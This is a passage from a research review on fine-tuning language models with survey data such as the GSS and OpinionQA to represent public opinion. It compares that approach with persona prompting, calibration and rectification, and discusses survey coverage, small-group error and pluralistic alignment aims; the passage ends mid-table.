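*OpinionGPT* learned from Reddit text, so its result isn't direct evidence against survey fine-tuning. But training on the share of a group that chose each answer has a related gap, because those shares don't show which answers came from the same person. If half of a group favours stricter gun permits and half favours the death penalty, these could be the same people or two halves with no overlap. Kim and Lee's method avoids this gap. Williams and colleagues propose testing for it by having a model complete a whole questionnaire with its earlier answers in view.

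### Does the correction reach ordinary writing?

Survey fine-tuning targets only the letters that label answers to multiple-choice questions, but most people who use a chatbot ask for advice, explanations or text and never give it such questions. The training could also change the model's ordinary sentences, because the same parameters produce them, but nothing in the training data specifies how.

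In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) looked for such a change. Jo trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small chat model, on the response distributions of OpinionQA questions. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.13 on questions left out of training, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. Jo then gave both versions of the model eight ordinary prompts and collected 100 replies to each. Two prompts asked for the model's views on the death penalty and universal healthcare, and others asked for a joke, a short story or the capital of France.

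Jo saw no difference between the two versions' replies. This suggests that fine-tuning had no obvious side effects, but also that its benefit was limited, since the model moved closer to the public on survey questions without visibly changing how it discussed political issues. The evidence is weak because Jo judged the replies by reading them and only two prompts concerned politics. A larger model might also carry over more of what it learned from survey questions to open-ended replies.

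Training on written answers did change the model's writing, but not usefully. Jo trained another copy of the model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as "name something people read". The answers are a word or a short phrase, and the model learned that format along with the content. Its replies became shorter, about a third of its stories broke off early, and its jokes consistently stopped before the punchline.

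There is some evidence that training on survey answers carries over to other tasks. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, CultureLLM's training improved performance on tasks such as detecting offensive language. Jo found that training on one survey topic brought answers on almost every other topic closer to people's, with some of the largest gains when a model trained on politics or COVID-19 answered questions about trust. In both cases the model chooses from a fixed list, so neither result shows that it would give a low-income user better advice about debt or stop making the engineers in its stories men.

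Researchers could run a better test by conducting Grief-Albert and colleagues' free-text interviews before and after survey fine-tuning. This would show whether the shift persists when the model no longer chooses among lettered answers.

### Lost knowledge and weaker safeguards

Jo also tested the models on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions testing general knowledge of 57 subjects. After training on OpinionQA, the model was less certain and less often right on almost all of the 15 subjects Jo selected at random to display. Training on *Family Feud* had the opposite effect. OpinionQA and MMLU both use lettered options, and Jo suggests that learning to treat the letters as shares of public opinion may interfere with using them to mark the correct answer. If so, the model may still know the facts and do worse mainly on tests of this form. But *From Surveys to Narratives* reports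 interference with factual knowledge, which is a reason not to assume that.

This loss matters less to pollsters than to chatbot developers. A research team can load the LoRA parameters for a poll and remove them afterward. The loss is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make an everyday assistant more representative, because users would get the damage along with the correction.

Survey fine-tuning may also weaken safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) found that training a model to hold particular values, even positive or neutral ones, can make it less safe or lead it to present itself as more human. That research concerns values in general, not survey answers, and Jo's tests don't cover safety. Survey fine-tuning might do less harm because it changes so little of what a model writes. Teams that start from a base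 model, as Suh and colleagues do, have no safety training to lose, but their models are unsuitable as public assistants.

### Opinions that have changed since the survey

A survey records opinion at one time, and a model trained on it may keep giving the same answers for years. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) examined how well models follow change. The researchers collected 10,360 cases in which a survey asked the same question in the same country in two different years, across 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, estimated the percentage of people who chose each option in each year. For each model, the researchers kept the three quarters of question and country combinations on which it did best, to avoid testing it on countries it had no information about.

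When opinion had shifted noticeably between the two years, a model's estimates for both years were closer to the real answers from just one of them in 80 to 87 percent of cases. The models often got the direction of a large shift right but underestimated its size, and some gave identical figures for both years. For large shifts, they got the direction right in 82 to 94 percent of cases on family and life priorities, but in only about half on democracy and social inequality.

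Naming the year in the prompt helped little, improving 20 to 44 percent of estimates, depending on the model, and making a similar share worse. When the prompt gave no year, the estimate was closest to the most recent survey in fewer than half of cases. A user who asks what people think today may therefore get an answer that fits an earlier decade.

None of the six models had been fine-tuned on survey data, and doing so could help or hurt. Training on a single survey would tie a model more firmly to that survey's date. Training on a long series such as the GSS, with the year in every prompt, would give it examples of change to learn from. Saha and colleagues suggest going further and training models to predict the shift between two surveys. Wei and Zhu took a step in this direction by using GSS data up to 2021 to predict the 2022 answers, but one year is a short time for most attitudes to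 change.

A model trained only on the most popular answer to each survey question learns nothing from a shift in opinion that leaves that answer unchanged. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule a very bad way to govern fell from 70 percent in 1996 to 39 percent in 2018, yet "very bad" remained the most popular answer. The most popular answer stayed the same in 68 percent of the cases in which opinion had shifted.

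Developers can retrain a small model within minutes, as in the Bielik experiment, so updating one takes little computing. The new survey is the expensive part, and researchers need one even to find out whether the old model is still accurate.

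## Is a representative survey the right target?

Survey fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a survey's answers, so even a perfect match would keep the survey's gaps and errors. Developers also have to decide whether a model should answer as the public does. Such answers are useful to a pollster but less so to someone who wants medical advice.

### Whom the GSS reaches

The GSS covers only adults who live in households, according to *GSS Sampling Design and Weighting*, and the share of people it leaves out varies by age. It misses young adults in dormitories or barracks, old people in nursing homes, and prisoners. NORC interviewed only in English until 2006, when it added Spanish, and people who speak neither language are still left out. A model trained on the whole series therefore learns about Hispanic opinion in the 1980s only from Hispanic people who spoke English.

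NORC has also changed how it selects people. From 1972 to 1974, interviewers had quotas to fill within each selected block, which gave them some choice over whom to interview. According to the *GSS Codebook*, the National Science Foundation's grant for 1975 to 1977 paid for a full probability sample. NORC used both designs for a time, so researchers could tell whether any jump in the share of very happy people came from the new design or from a real change.

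There was no such overlap when the pandemic stopped face-to-face interviews in 2020. Most people answered the 2021 survey on the web and some by telephone, according to NORC. In 2022 and 2024, NORC decided at random whether to offer people the web questionnaire or a face-to-face interview first. This random assignment helps researchers measure the effect of the method in those years, but not in 2021. NORC advises anyone reporting results from the three surveys to warn readers that apparent changes in opinion may come from the new methods.

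That warning also applies to models fine-tuned on recent GSS data, including those of Kim and Lee and of Wei and Zhu. If people admit unhappiness more readily on a web page than to an interviewer, a model trained on these data would learn a fall in happiness that was due to the change in survey method.

There is some evidence that survey method affects answers. In 2024, NORC added 677 Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander members of AmeriSpeak, its standing panel, to the GSS. They all answered on the web. Wells and colleagues compared their answers to 144 questions with those of the same groups in the main sample. For both Black and Hispanic people, answers differed significantly on at least a fifth of the questions, compared with about one in twenty expected by chance. Many of these questions concerned social issues or confidence in institutions, on which earlier GSS research had also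 found that method affects answers. But the samples also differed in education, with only 6.7 percent of the Black panel members not having finished high school, compared with 13.9 percent of Black respondents in the main sample.

The GSS main sample had a response rate of 44.6 percent in 2024. The rate for the AmeriSpeak members was 3.5 percent, which also counts people who declined to join the panel or later left it as nonrespondents. The GSS does well by comparison, but more than half of the people it selects still don't take part. NORC's recommended weight adjusts for nonresponse, but it can't correct for differences between respondents and nonrespondents who match on the traits it uses. For example, among married women of the same age, race, region and education, those who trust strangers may be more likely to accept an invitation. The survey would then overstate trust, and a model trained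 on it would learn the error.

### What would a model learn without the weights?

Women made up 55.4 percent of the 2024 respondents in one unweighted count, compared with about 51 percent of US adults. The 55.4 percent figure is consistent with Wells and colleagues' tables, in which women make up an unweighted 61.2 percent of Black respondents, 54.3 percent of Hispanic respondents and 48.9 percent of Asian and Pacific Islander respondents. The total would reach 55.4 percent if about 55 percent of the remaining respondents were women, which is plausible.

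This imbalance has little effect on most national opinion figures. If 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men support a policy, the correct national figure is 50.2 percent, and the unweighted one is 51.1 percent. The effect is larger if a developer uses the raw records to teach a model the makeup of the population. Of every 1,000 people the model generated, 554 would be women, as would 612 of every 1,000 Black people. The usual complaint is that models overrepresent men, but this model would overrepresent women, entirely because of the data meant to correct it.

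### How many people stand behind each group?

A national sample of 3,309 people is large enough for national figures but not for detailed groups. Dividing it by two sexes, four age bands, four levels of education and four racial groups gives 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 128 cells, with an average of about 26 people in each. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* )

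where *p* is the share who gave an answer and *n* is the number of people. With *p* at 0.5 and *n* at 26, it is 0.098, or about 10 percentage points. A survey could easily report 40 or 60 percent for a group that is evenly split.

The table assumes that each racial group divides evenly among its 32 cells, but many cells are smaller than the average. The GSS also asks many questions of only part of its sample.

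| Cell | Average number of people | Standard error for a 50 percent answer |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, question put to everyone | 26 | 10 points |
| All groups, question put to half the sample | 13 | 14 points |
| Black respondents, question put to everyone | 18 or 19 | 12 points |
| Asian respondents, question put to everyone | 5 | 21 points |
| Asian respondents, question put to half the sample | 3 | 30 points |

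These figures are optimistic, because unequal weights and the clustering of interviews in selected areas make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The effective sample size is the number of people in a simple random sample that would give equally precise results. Wells and colleagues put the typical effective size for the 592 Black respondents at 179, so the standard error for the whole group is nearly 4 points instead of 2. The 28 Cuban respondents had an effective size of 21, and the 28 respondents in the "other Asian" category had one of 13, which give standard errors of 11 and 14 points.

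Adding respondents raises the effective sample size by less than the number added. AmeriSpeak supplied 241 more Black respondents, but the effective sample size rose by only 73. Combining years would help more, but it would mix old opinions with new ones. A standard error of 3 points in every cell would require about 278 people per cell, or 35,600 in total. That is almost 11 surveys the size of the 2024 one, which would take about two decades at one survey every two years.

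Small cells are less of a problem in training than in testing. A model learns from all of them together, so their random errors partly cancel, but a test of one cell relies on only that cell's few answers.

### What the questions leave out

Most GSS questions offer a fixed list of answers. On welfare, for example, respondents say whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount. Someone who wants more money for disabled people and less for everyone else has to choose one of these, so a model trained on the answers can't learn that view. It also can't learn about subjects the researchers didn't think to include. A low-income family may worry most about a landlord or an unreliable bus, and the survey may have no question about either.

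Question wording also affects the target. NORC asks some respondents about spending on "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare", and far more of them say the country spends too little. A model trained on only one version would learn opinions that partly reflect the wording.

Open questions, which people answer in their own words, could fill some of these gaps. In a follow-up to the 2024 survey, NORC asked open questions about the most important issues facing America and about who lives in the respondent's household. It then had respondents sort their own answers into the usual GSS categories, to check how well human coders and language models did the same job. A developer could also train a model on the full written answers. In the NORC slides *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, Huang reports that this kind of fine-tuning made the wording of models' replies more like people's and gave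 the models a variety of attitudes.

American data can't establish what people in other countries think. The categories don't transfer well either, since American race and party labels have no equivalent in many countries, and designers of a US survey have no reason to record caste or clan. When Czolgowski and Iyasele corrected a Polish model for five kinds of American, its errors grew for most Chinese personas. The GSS does include question sets from the International Social Survey Programme that are also used in other countries, and these could provide a shared target on a few subjects. Correcting the male skew in Hindi or Swahili stories would require evidence about India or East Africa, and probably example stories as well as survey answers.

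### Three ways to represent the public

A better survey would not settle what a model should do with the answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims, each of which could count as representing people fairly.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it.

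Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a chosen point of view, such as that of a religion, a school of philosophy or a demographic group. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does. The table shows the answers 100 users would get if each asked about the death penalty in a country where 55 percent support it and 45 percent oppose it.

| Aim | What the 100 users get | Where it fits best |
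|---|---|---|
| Overton | All 100 get both positions, with reasons | Advice on a disputed question |
| Steerable | Each gets the view of the group or tradition they name | Debate practice, characters in fiction, answers for one group |
| Distributional | 55 get support and 45 get opposition | A simulated national poll |

A survey simulator needs distributional pluralism, and it must also be steerable if it reports on separate groups. SubPOP trains for both.

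Distributional pluralism works badly for a model that gives advice. The model's answers are representative as a set, but each user sees only one side. Someone deciding whether to have an operation gains more from the main options and the reasons for each than from a reply drawn at random in proportion to public opinion.

None of the three aims suits a question with a known answer. Kim and Lee's GSS data include questions that test knowledge. If a quarter of Americans get one wrong, an accurate simulator must get it wrong a quarter of the time, while an assistant should give the right answer every time. Training one model for both jobs risks the kind of damage that Jo found on a test of general knowledge. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a single model may not be able to satisfy every kind of pluralism at once.

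Survey data could still help to build an adviser. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the reasonable answers by polling people for their views, grouping similar ones and keeping those with enough support. A high threshold for support could exclude a view that only 2 percent of the public holds, even though it may be the majority view in a small religious group. If the threshold is too low, the adviser may give a fringe claim the same space as a well-supported one. Stating how much support or evidence each answer has would reduce this false balance, although models have struggled to do so.

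Developers can also train for the Overton aim directly. Modular Pluralism uses several models toward that aim, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several perspectives without a separate model to merge them.

### Should a model copy majority opinion?

The case for copying public opinion is strongest in research. A simulator that left out prejudice would be useless to someone who studies prejudice, and post-trained models already understate hostility between political parties. Matching the share of people who hold each opinion also preserves minority views, which ordinary post-training can remove almost entirely.

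There is also a democratic argument for using a representative survey. Without a public standard, an assistant's default opinions come from developers and a small number of raters. A probability sample is at least a standard that outsiders can check.

Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that expresses each opinion as often as the public holds it will repeat a harmful view more often the more common that view is. A model matched to American opinion in the early 1990s would have opposed same-sex marriage in most of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest excluding unreasonable views first, but someone would then have to decide which views to exclude, and using a survey was supposed to spare developers that choice.

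Another question is whose distribution a general assistant should match. Only about one in twenty of the world's adults is American, so a chatbot that perfectly matched the US General Social Survey would misrepresent most of humanity. Matching the assistant's own users would favour the groups that already use it most. For many open-ended requests, nobody has data on how often people would give each answer.

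Another use of a representative sample is to have its members judge answers instead of supplying them. Sorensen and colleagues describe this as a jury, in which each member scores every possible answer and a formula combines the scores:

*w* = ( (*j*₁^(1−α) + *j*₂^(1−α) + … + *j*ₙ^(1−α)) ÷ *n* )^(1/(1−α))

Here *j*₁, *j*₂ and so on are the members' scores, *n* is the number of members, and α sets how much weight the least satisfied members get. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score. When α is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so a product of the scores replaces it. Suppose three people score two pieces of advice.

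| | Scores | α = 0 | α = 2 | α very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that delights two people and offends one | 9, 9, 1 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Advice that all three find acceptable | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5 |

The first piece of advice has the higher average score, but the second wins if the formula gives more weight to the person who is worst off. So a representative jury doesn't settle whether the majority should prevail, but developers who use one have to state their choice as a number that others can dispute. The method also needs many scores from each person, or a model that predicts them, whose predictions could have the same errors as a simulated survey.

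### Speaking for people nobody asked

Some researchers object to simulating survey respondents with language models, whatever survey the models are trained to match. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that models tend to describe groups as outsiders see them. Web text rarely identifies its author, but it often names the group it is about. Text about blind people may therefore have been written by sighted people, and a model told to answer as a blind person draws on such text.

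To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered in the persona of each group. The researchers collected 100 free-text replies from each source and used six similarity measures to see whether the models' replies were closer to the members' own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

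One question was what it is like to have a given identity in America. With six measures and four models, there were 24 comparisons for each group. The models' replies were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of them for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, with 48 comparisons per group, the same was true in 32 for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but in only 15 for white people. In one reply about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, dwelt on being unable to see the border. The pattern did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to reword something positively.

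The models' replies also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. The researchers sorted replies to each question into five categories, and 100 replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's text became incoherent, and its range of opinion was still narrower than people's. Replacing "a Black man" with a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought replies closer to those of Black participants but didn't remove the problem. This method also can't be used for blindness, because no name signals that someone is blind.

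Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023, but they expect newer ones to have the same faults if developers keep training them the same way on online text. They don't extend this prediction to training on data that link people's identities to their own words. Survey data are close to that kind, because the answers come from members of the group and the fine-tuning target includes their disagreements. Survey fine-tuning should therefore reduce both faults on multiple-choice questions, but it may do little for free text, which is what Wang and colleagues measured. For example, a fine-tuned model could put the right probability on each answer about immigration and still write about blindness as a sighted person imagines it.

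Wang and colleagues' moral objection applies even to an accurate model. Other people have often spoken for disabled people, sometimes against their wishes. Carers and relatives of autistic people, for example, have pressed for medical treatment where autistic people themselves wanted accommodation and less stigma. If a model replaces a group's members in research, they lose the chance to raise something the researcher hadn't considered, even if the model predicts their answers perfectly. Wang and colleagues also cite the worry that if people's choices, such as votes, can be predicted cheaply, letting them decide for themselves will seem wasteful.

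Surveys and simulated respondents both speak for people nobody asked, but a survey gives those people a chance of being selected. Each GSS respondent stands for roughly 80,000 adults and can refuse to answer, change their mind or complain about the question. A simulated respondent can do none of this on anyone's behalf. The objection to speaking for people through a model is therefore strongest when the model replaces a group's only opportunity to be heard, and weakest when people will answer the real survey anyway.

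### What pollsters accept

The organisations behind the main training surveys don't accept models as substitutes for respondents. Pew's policy is that real people answer its surveys and that it doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). Its staff do use AI to write code and sort open-ended answers into categories. Smith's poor results with digital twins, published two days after the policy, support it.

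NORC also holds that good human data are indispensable, as the title of its *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* suggests. Lerner (2024), a NORC methodologist, argues in *The Promise & Pitfalls of AI-Augmented Survey Research* that language models can't fully capture the nuances of human behaviour, but welcomes other uses of AI. NORC is still studying synthetic respondents. The programme of an American Statistical Association (2026) conference lists a talk, with a NORC co-author, on integrating them with panels of real people. Both organisations earn their income from human surveys, so they have an interest in the outcome, but survey fine-tuning also depends on the data they collect.

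The case for limited uses of simulated answers is good. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) accept them for clearly labelled pretests, pilot work and exploratory checks in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research whose authors include staff from Pew and NORC. For example, a model can complete a draft questionnaire hundreds of times and reveal that one combination of answers skips a section or leads to a loop. The simulated answers don't need to be representative for this, and people still answer the final survey. Wang and colleagues also allow simulated answers in pilot studies and in research that would expose participants to distressing material.

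Even in a pretest, broken routing is easier for a model to find than confusing wording. Routing is a matter of logic, but a model that reads fluently may have no trouble with a sentence that confuses someone who left school at 15. Fine-tuning on surveys wouldn't necessarily help, because the training data contain people's final answers and not their misunderstandings.

Rothschild and colleagues consider it riskier to use simulated answers to fill gaps in real data, especially for groups with few or no respondents. They consider replacing real data entirely the riskiest use. They avoid the term "synthetic sample" because no sampling takes place, and they question whether a model's answers count as public opinion. They propose requiring researchers to disclose which tasks they gave to AI, how many humans took part and how they checked the results.

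They also expect simulated answers to be least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to reach. If they are right, simulation will appear to save the most money on the people a model is most likely to misrepresent.

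## Do prompting or statistical correction work better?

Prompting and statistical correction are both cheaper than survey fine-tuning, and neither changes the model. Prompting adds information about the respondent to the request, while statistical correction uses real people's answers to adjust the model's figures afterward. Correction is the safer way to estimate a single figure, such as national support for a policy, if there is money to interview at least a small sample. Prompting needs no interviews, but it has done badly in most recent tests.

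### The original case for prompting

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) made the original case for persona prompts in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote short descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, and had a language model predict how each person voted. The predictions were right 90 percent of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. The descriptions included party identification, which predicts most Americans' votes by itself, so votes were easier to predict than answers to most survey questions.

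The first large objection came from Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. They had ChatGPT answer as ANES respondents and rate social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer". The average ratings were close to those in the human survey, but individual ratings varied too little. Regression coefficients, which measure how strongly a trait such as age is associated with a rating, differed significantly from the human survey's in 48 percent of comparisons. *Beyond the Mean* reports that the direction reversed in about 32 percent of cases. The same prompt also gave different results over three months. ChatGPT's answers could have been used to estimate average ratings, but not to find which voters felt most warmly toward a group.

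### Does more information about each person help?

One response to this objection is to give the model more information about each respondent. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) took 1,784 Americans and put each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text, into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The people and their "digital twins" then answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 preregistered outcomes.

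| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error, with errors measured as a fraction of the scale. The correlation shows whether people who score high on an outcome have twins who also score high.

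Full twins, which used the 500 answers, were no more accurate than prompts with only demographic traits (the difference of 0.002 is not significant), but they ranked people better. Suppose two people with the same demographic traits rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic prompt might give 3 for both, and full twins might give 3 and 5. All four estimates are one point off, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

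The twins' average answer to a question typically differed from the people's average by 0.352 standard deviations. An average from *n* randomly chosen people has a typical error of 1/√*n* standard deviations, which equals 0.352 when *n* is about 8. Peng and colleagues round this to 10, so a pollster who interviewed about ten people could estimate the average as accurately as all the twins do. Making more twins would not help, because their errors are mostly in the same direction and don't cancel.

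The extra information didn't remove demographic skew either. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for political moderates. They also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got no better results overall.

Some of prompting's earlier successes may have come from memorization. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a classic experiment that was probably described in the model's training data, but not in a newly designed experiment.

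Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported a more favourable result in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, which used transcripts of two-hour interviews as profiles. The simulations predicted participants' GSS answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers. Peng and colleagues point out that the transcripts are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues also calculated correlations across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. A model can do well on the first measure just by giving higher ratings to statements that are popular with everyone.

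Pollsters who already have past answers to a question may not need a language model to predict how individuals will answer it. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared simulated respondents from four language models with four ordinary statistical methods trained on survey data. The statistical methods predicted individual answers better, and one of them, random forest, had the lowest error on all three outcomes.

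### Can persona prompts reproduce group differences?

Smith's Pew test of digital twins and Ratto's comparison of three leading models had already found large errors for demographic groups. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether models at least get the direction of group differences right. They gave 640 invented Korean profiles and eight questions on environmental and family policy to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. For each question, the models chose between two positions. The researchers then compared pairs of groups, such as men and women, to check whether the group that favoured a position more in a national survey also favoured it more in the simulation.

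No model got the direction of the difference between groups right in more than 51 of 110 comparisons, and the worst got 29 right. GPT-6-sol matched the real direction in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in the other 10, which is about as good as guessing. In 71 of the comparisons, the real groups differed by five points or less, so chance in the survey could have decided the direction. But GPT-6-sol did no better on the 39 larger differences, matching 14 and reversing 19.

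The researchers also varied how much personal detail the prompt contained. With no profile, GPT-6-sol's figures differed from the survey's by an average of 41 points. The gap was 30 points with four demographic traits and 31 with a full life story. The survey respondents answered a longer questionnaire with five to nine options per question, which could explain part of the gap, but giving the model that questionnaire didn't close it.

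Jang and colleagues got better results when they simulated a 2017 Korean poll about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. When real support differed by more than five points between groups, the models usually identified the more supportive group. But their estimates of each group's support were still wrong by an average of 10 to 32 points, depending on the model.

Verasight found a similar pattern in the United States, using elections whose results could not have been in the model's training data. Five weeks before the November 2026 elections, the company had GPT-6-sol predict the votes of 1,000 profiles in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. It then compared the forecasts, and public polling averages from the same day, with the preliminary election results.

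| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error. It combines the lean that all the forecasts share with the errors that differ between states:

typical error² = shared lean² + state-to-state error²

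Solving for the last term gives 6.0 points for the simulated voters and 5.1 for the polls. Most of the simulation's disadvantage therefore came from a stronger lean in one direction rather than from errors in distinguishing between states. Fourteen races are too few to be confident about a difference of 1.9 points. Verasight's commercial interest in the failure of simulated polls matters less here than in its earlier tests, because the company can't influence the election results it used as the standard.

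Verasight's simulated voters reproduced the direction of demographic divides well, with a correlation of 0.79 with subgroup estimates from a large voter survey, but made the divides too small. The worst errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A likely reason that prompting worked better here than on the eight Korean policy questions is that the profiles for those questions gave no indication of party. The Korean reactor profiles named each person's party, and Verasight matched its profiles to national figures on party identification. Prompting may therefore be adequate for opinions that follow party lines and poor for most others.

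Models may also hold information about groups that a prompt doesn't bring out. When Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, replaced the entire demographic identity in prompts for Mistral-7B, a small open model, the predicted answers changed by less than 2 percent of the size of their error. Robbani then trained a simple statistical predictor on the activity of one small component of the model. The predictor's estimates were 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey than the model's own answers, although they showed almost nothing about which groups ranked higher on a particular question. If fine-tuning draws on such unused information, that could help explain why Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned models did better than prompting on GSS questions.

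### Calibration

Calibration is a statistical correction that uses people's answers to old questions to adjust the model's answers to new ones. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* gives an example about trust in doctors and nurses. The model states shares of 60, 20, 20 and 0 percent for the four options, while the human shares are 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent. Each option gives one pair of numbers, such as 60 and 25. Researchers fit a regression to many such pairs to estimate the human share from the model's share. They then apply the regression to each option of a new question and rescale the results to sum to 100 percent.

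The researchers tested calibration on 15 models, three surveys and three ways of getting a distribution from a model. Calibration brought the models' answers closer to people's in 94.8 percent of combinations, by an average of 16.3 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Where it made the match worse, it did so by an average of 4.1 points. One to ten example distributions were enough to calibrate a model, compared with about 70,000 in SubPOP.

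Much of this gain probably comes from flattening answers that are too concentrated. For the strongest model in each family, the score rose from about 64 to 85 when researchers counted single answers, but only from 80 to 85 when the model stated percentages. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations without a persona prompt ended at 80.3, after starting between 46.5 and 75.3. That would happen if the regression gave every option an equal share whatever the model answered, which often scores well on this measure.

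Calibration also made the match worse for some demographic groups. It may not help on a new question, because the model's errors there may differ from its errors on the questions in the training data.

### Rectification

Rectification uses interviews on the new question itself. Statisticians also call it prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the basic formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976:

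corrected average = model's average over many profiles + average of (human answer − model's answer) among the people interviewed

Suppose a pollster has 10,000 profiles that match the population, perhaps from census data, and the model predicts that 62 percent of them support a policy. The pollster also interviews 400 people. The model predicts 60 percent support among these 400, but 51 percent say they support the policy. The model overestimates support in this group by 9 points, so the pollster subtracts 9 points from the 62 percent to get a corrected estimate of 53 percent.

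The same sum can be arranged as 51 + (62 − 60) = 53. Support in the interviews was 51 percent. The model's estimate is two points higher for the 10,000 profiles than for the 400 people, which suggests that the sample by chance included slightly too few likely supporters. The model contributes only this two-point adjustment, so if it overstated support by a further 30 points for everyone, its figures would be 92 and 90 and the result would still be 53.

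A biased model can therefore produce an unbiased estimate, but only if the interviews and the profiles represent the same population. Wei and Zhu stress that the method doesn't correct survey errors caused by nonresponse or poor coverage.

### When does rectification narrow the margin of error?

The 400 interviews alone have a margin of error of about 4.9 points. After rectification, uncertainty comes mainly from the differences between people's answers and the model's predictions:

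variance of the corrected average = (variance of the model's answers ÷ number of profiles) + (variance of human minus model answers ÷ number of interviews)

With 10,000 profiles the first term is tiny, so the margin narrows if the differences vary less than people's answers do. For that to happen, the model must predict who says yes, not just how many do.

The model can also make the margin wider. If its individual answers are unrelated to people's, subtracting them adds noise. When the model's answers vary as much as people's do, the correlation between them has to exceed 0.5 before the basic formula helps at all. An improved version protects against this by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight, λ (lambda):

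corrected average = people's average + λ × (model's average over the profiles − model's average for the people interviewed)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model. The pollster chooses the value that gives the smallest estimated variance. The table shows the margin of error in the example for models of different quality.

| Model | Weight | Margin of error |
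|---|---|---|
| None, interviews only | – | 4.9 points |
| Explains 40 percent of the variation between people | 1 | 3.8 points |
| Explains 10 percent of the variation | 1 | 4.7 points |
| Gives yes-or-no answers unrelated to people's | 1 | 6.9 points |
| The same unrelated answers | 0 | 4.9 points |

With a tuned weight and a very large number of profiles, *n* interviews give estimates as precise as *n* ÷ (1 − *r*²) interviews would alone, where *r* is the correlation between the model's answers and people's. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.20 for digital twins, at which 400 interviews would be as precise as about 417. At a correlation of 0.5, they would be as precise as 533.

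Gains in real surveys have been small. Wei and Zhu applied rectification to 37 opinion questions from the 2022 GSS, using about 3.4 million census profiles. On average, the best language model, a version of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering, helped as much as adding 2.8 percent more respondents, or about 100 interviews on a survey of 3,544 people. An ordinary statistical model trained on earlier GSS rounds helped as much as adding 7.5 percent, or about 270 interviews. The gains were larger for questions closely tied to people's circumstances, reaching 21 to 23 percent for topics such as home ownership, and smaller for many political and moral attitudes.

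A language model is more useful when a question has no past answers to train a statistical model on. GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of about 0.44 with people's answers to a question about their own health. The statistical model needed about 1,000 training answers to match that and did better with more.

### One correction for everyone can mislead about groups

Mozer shows that a shared correction cancels out when researchers compare two groups, so any difference between the model's errors for the two groups remains. The table gives an invented example with equal numbers of men and women.

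| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 50% | 54% | 52% |
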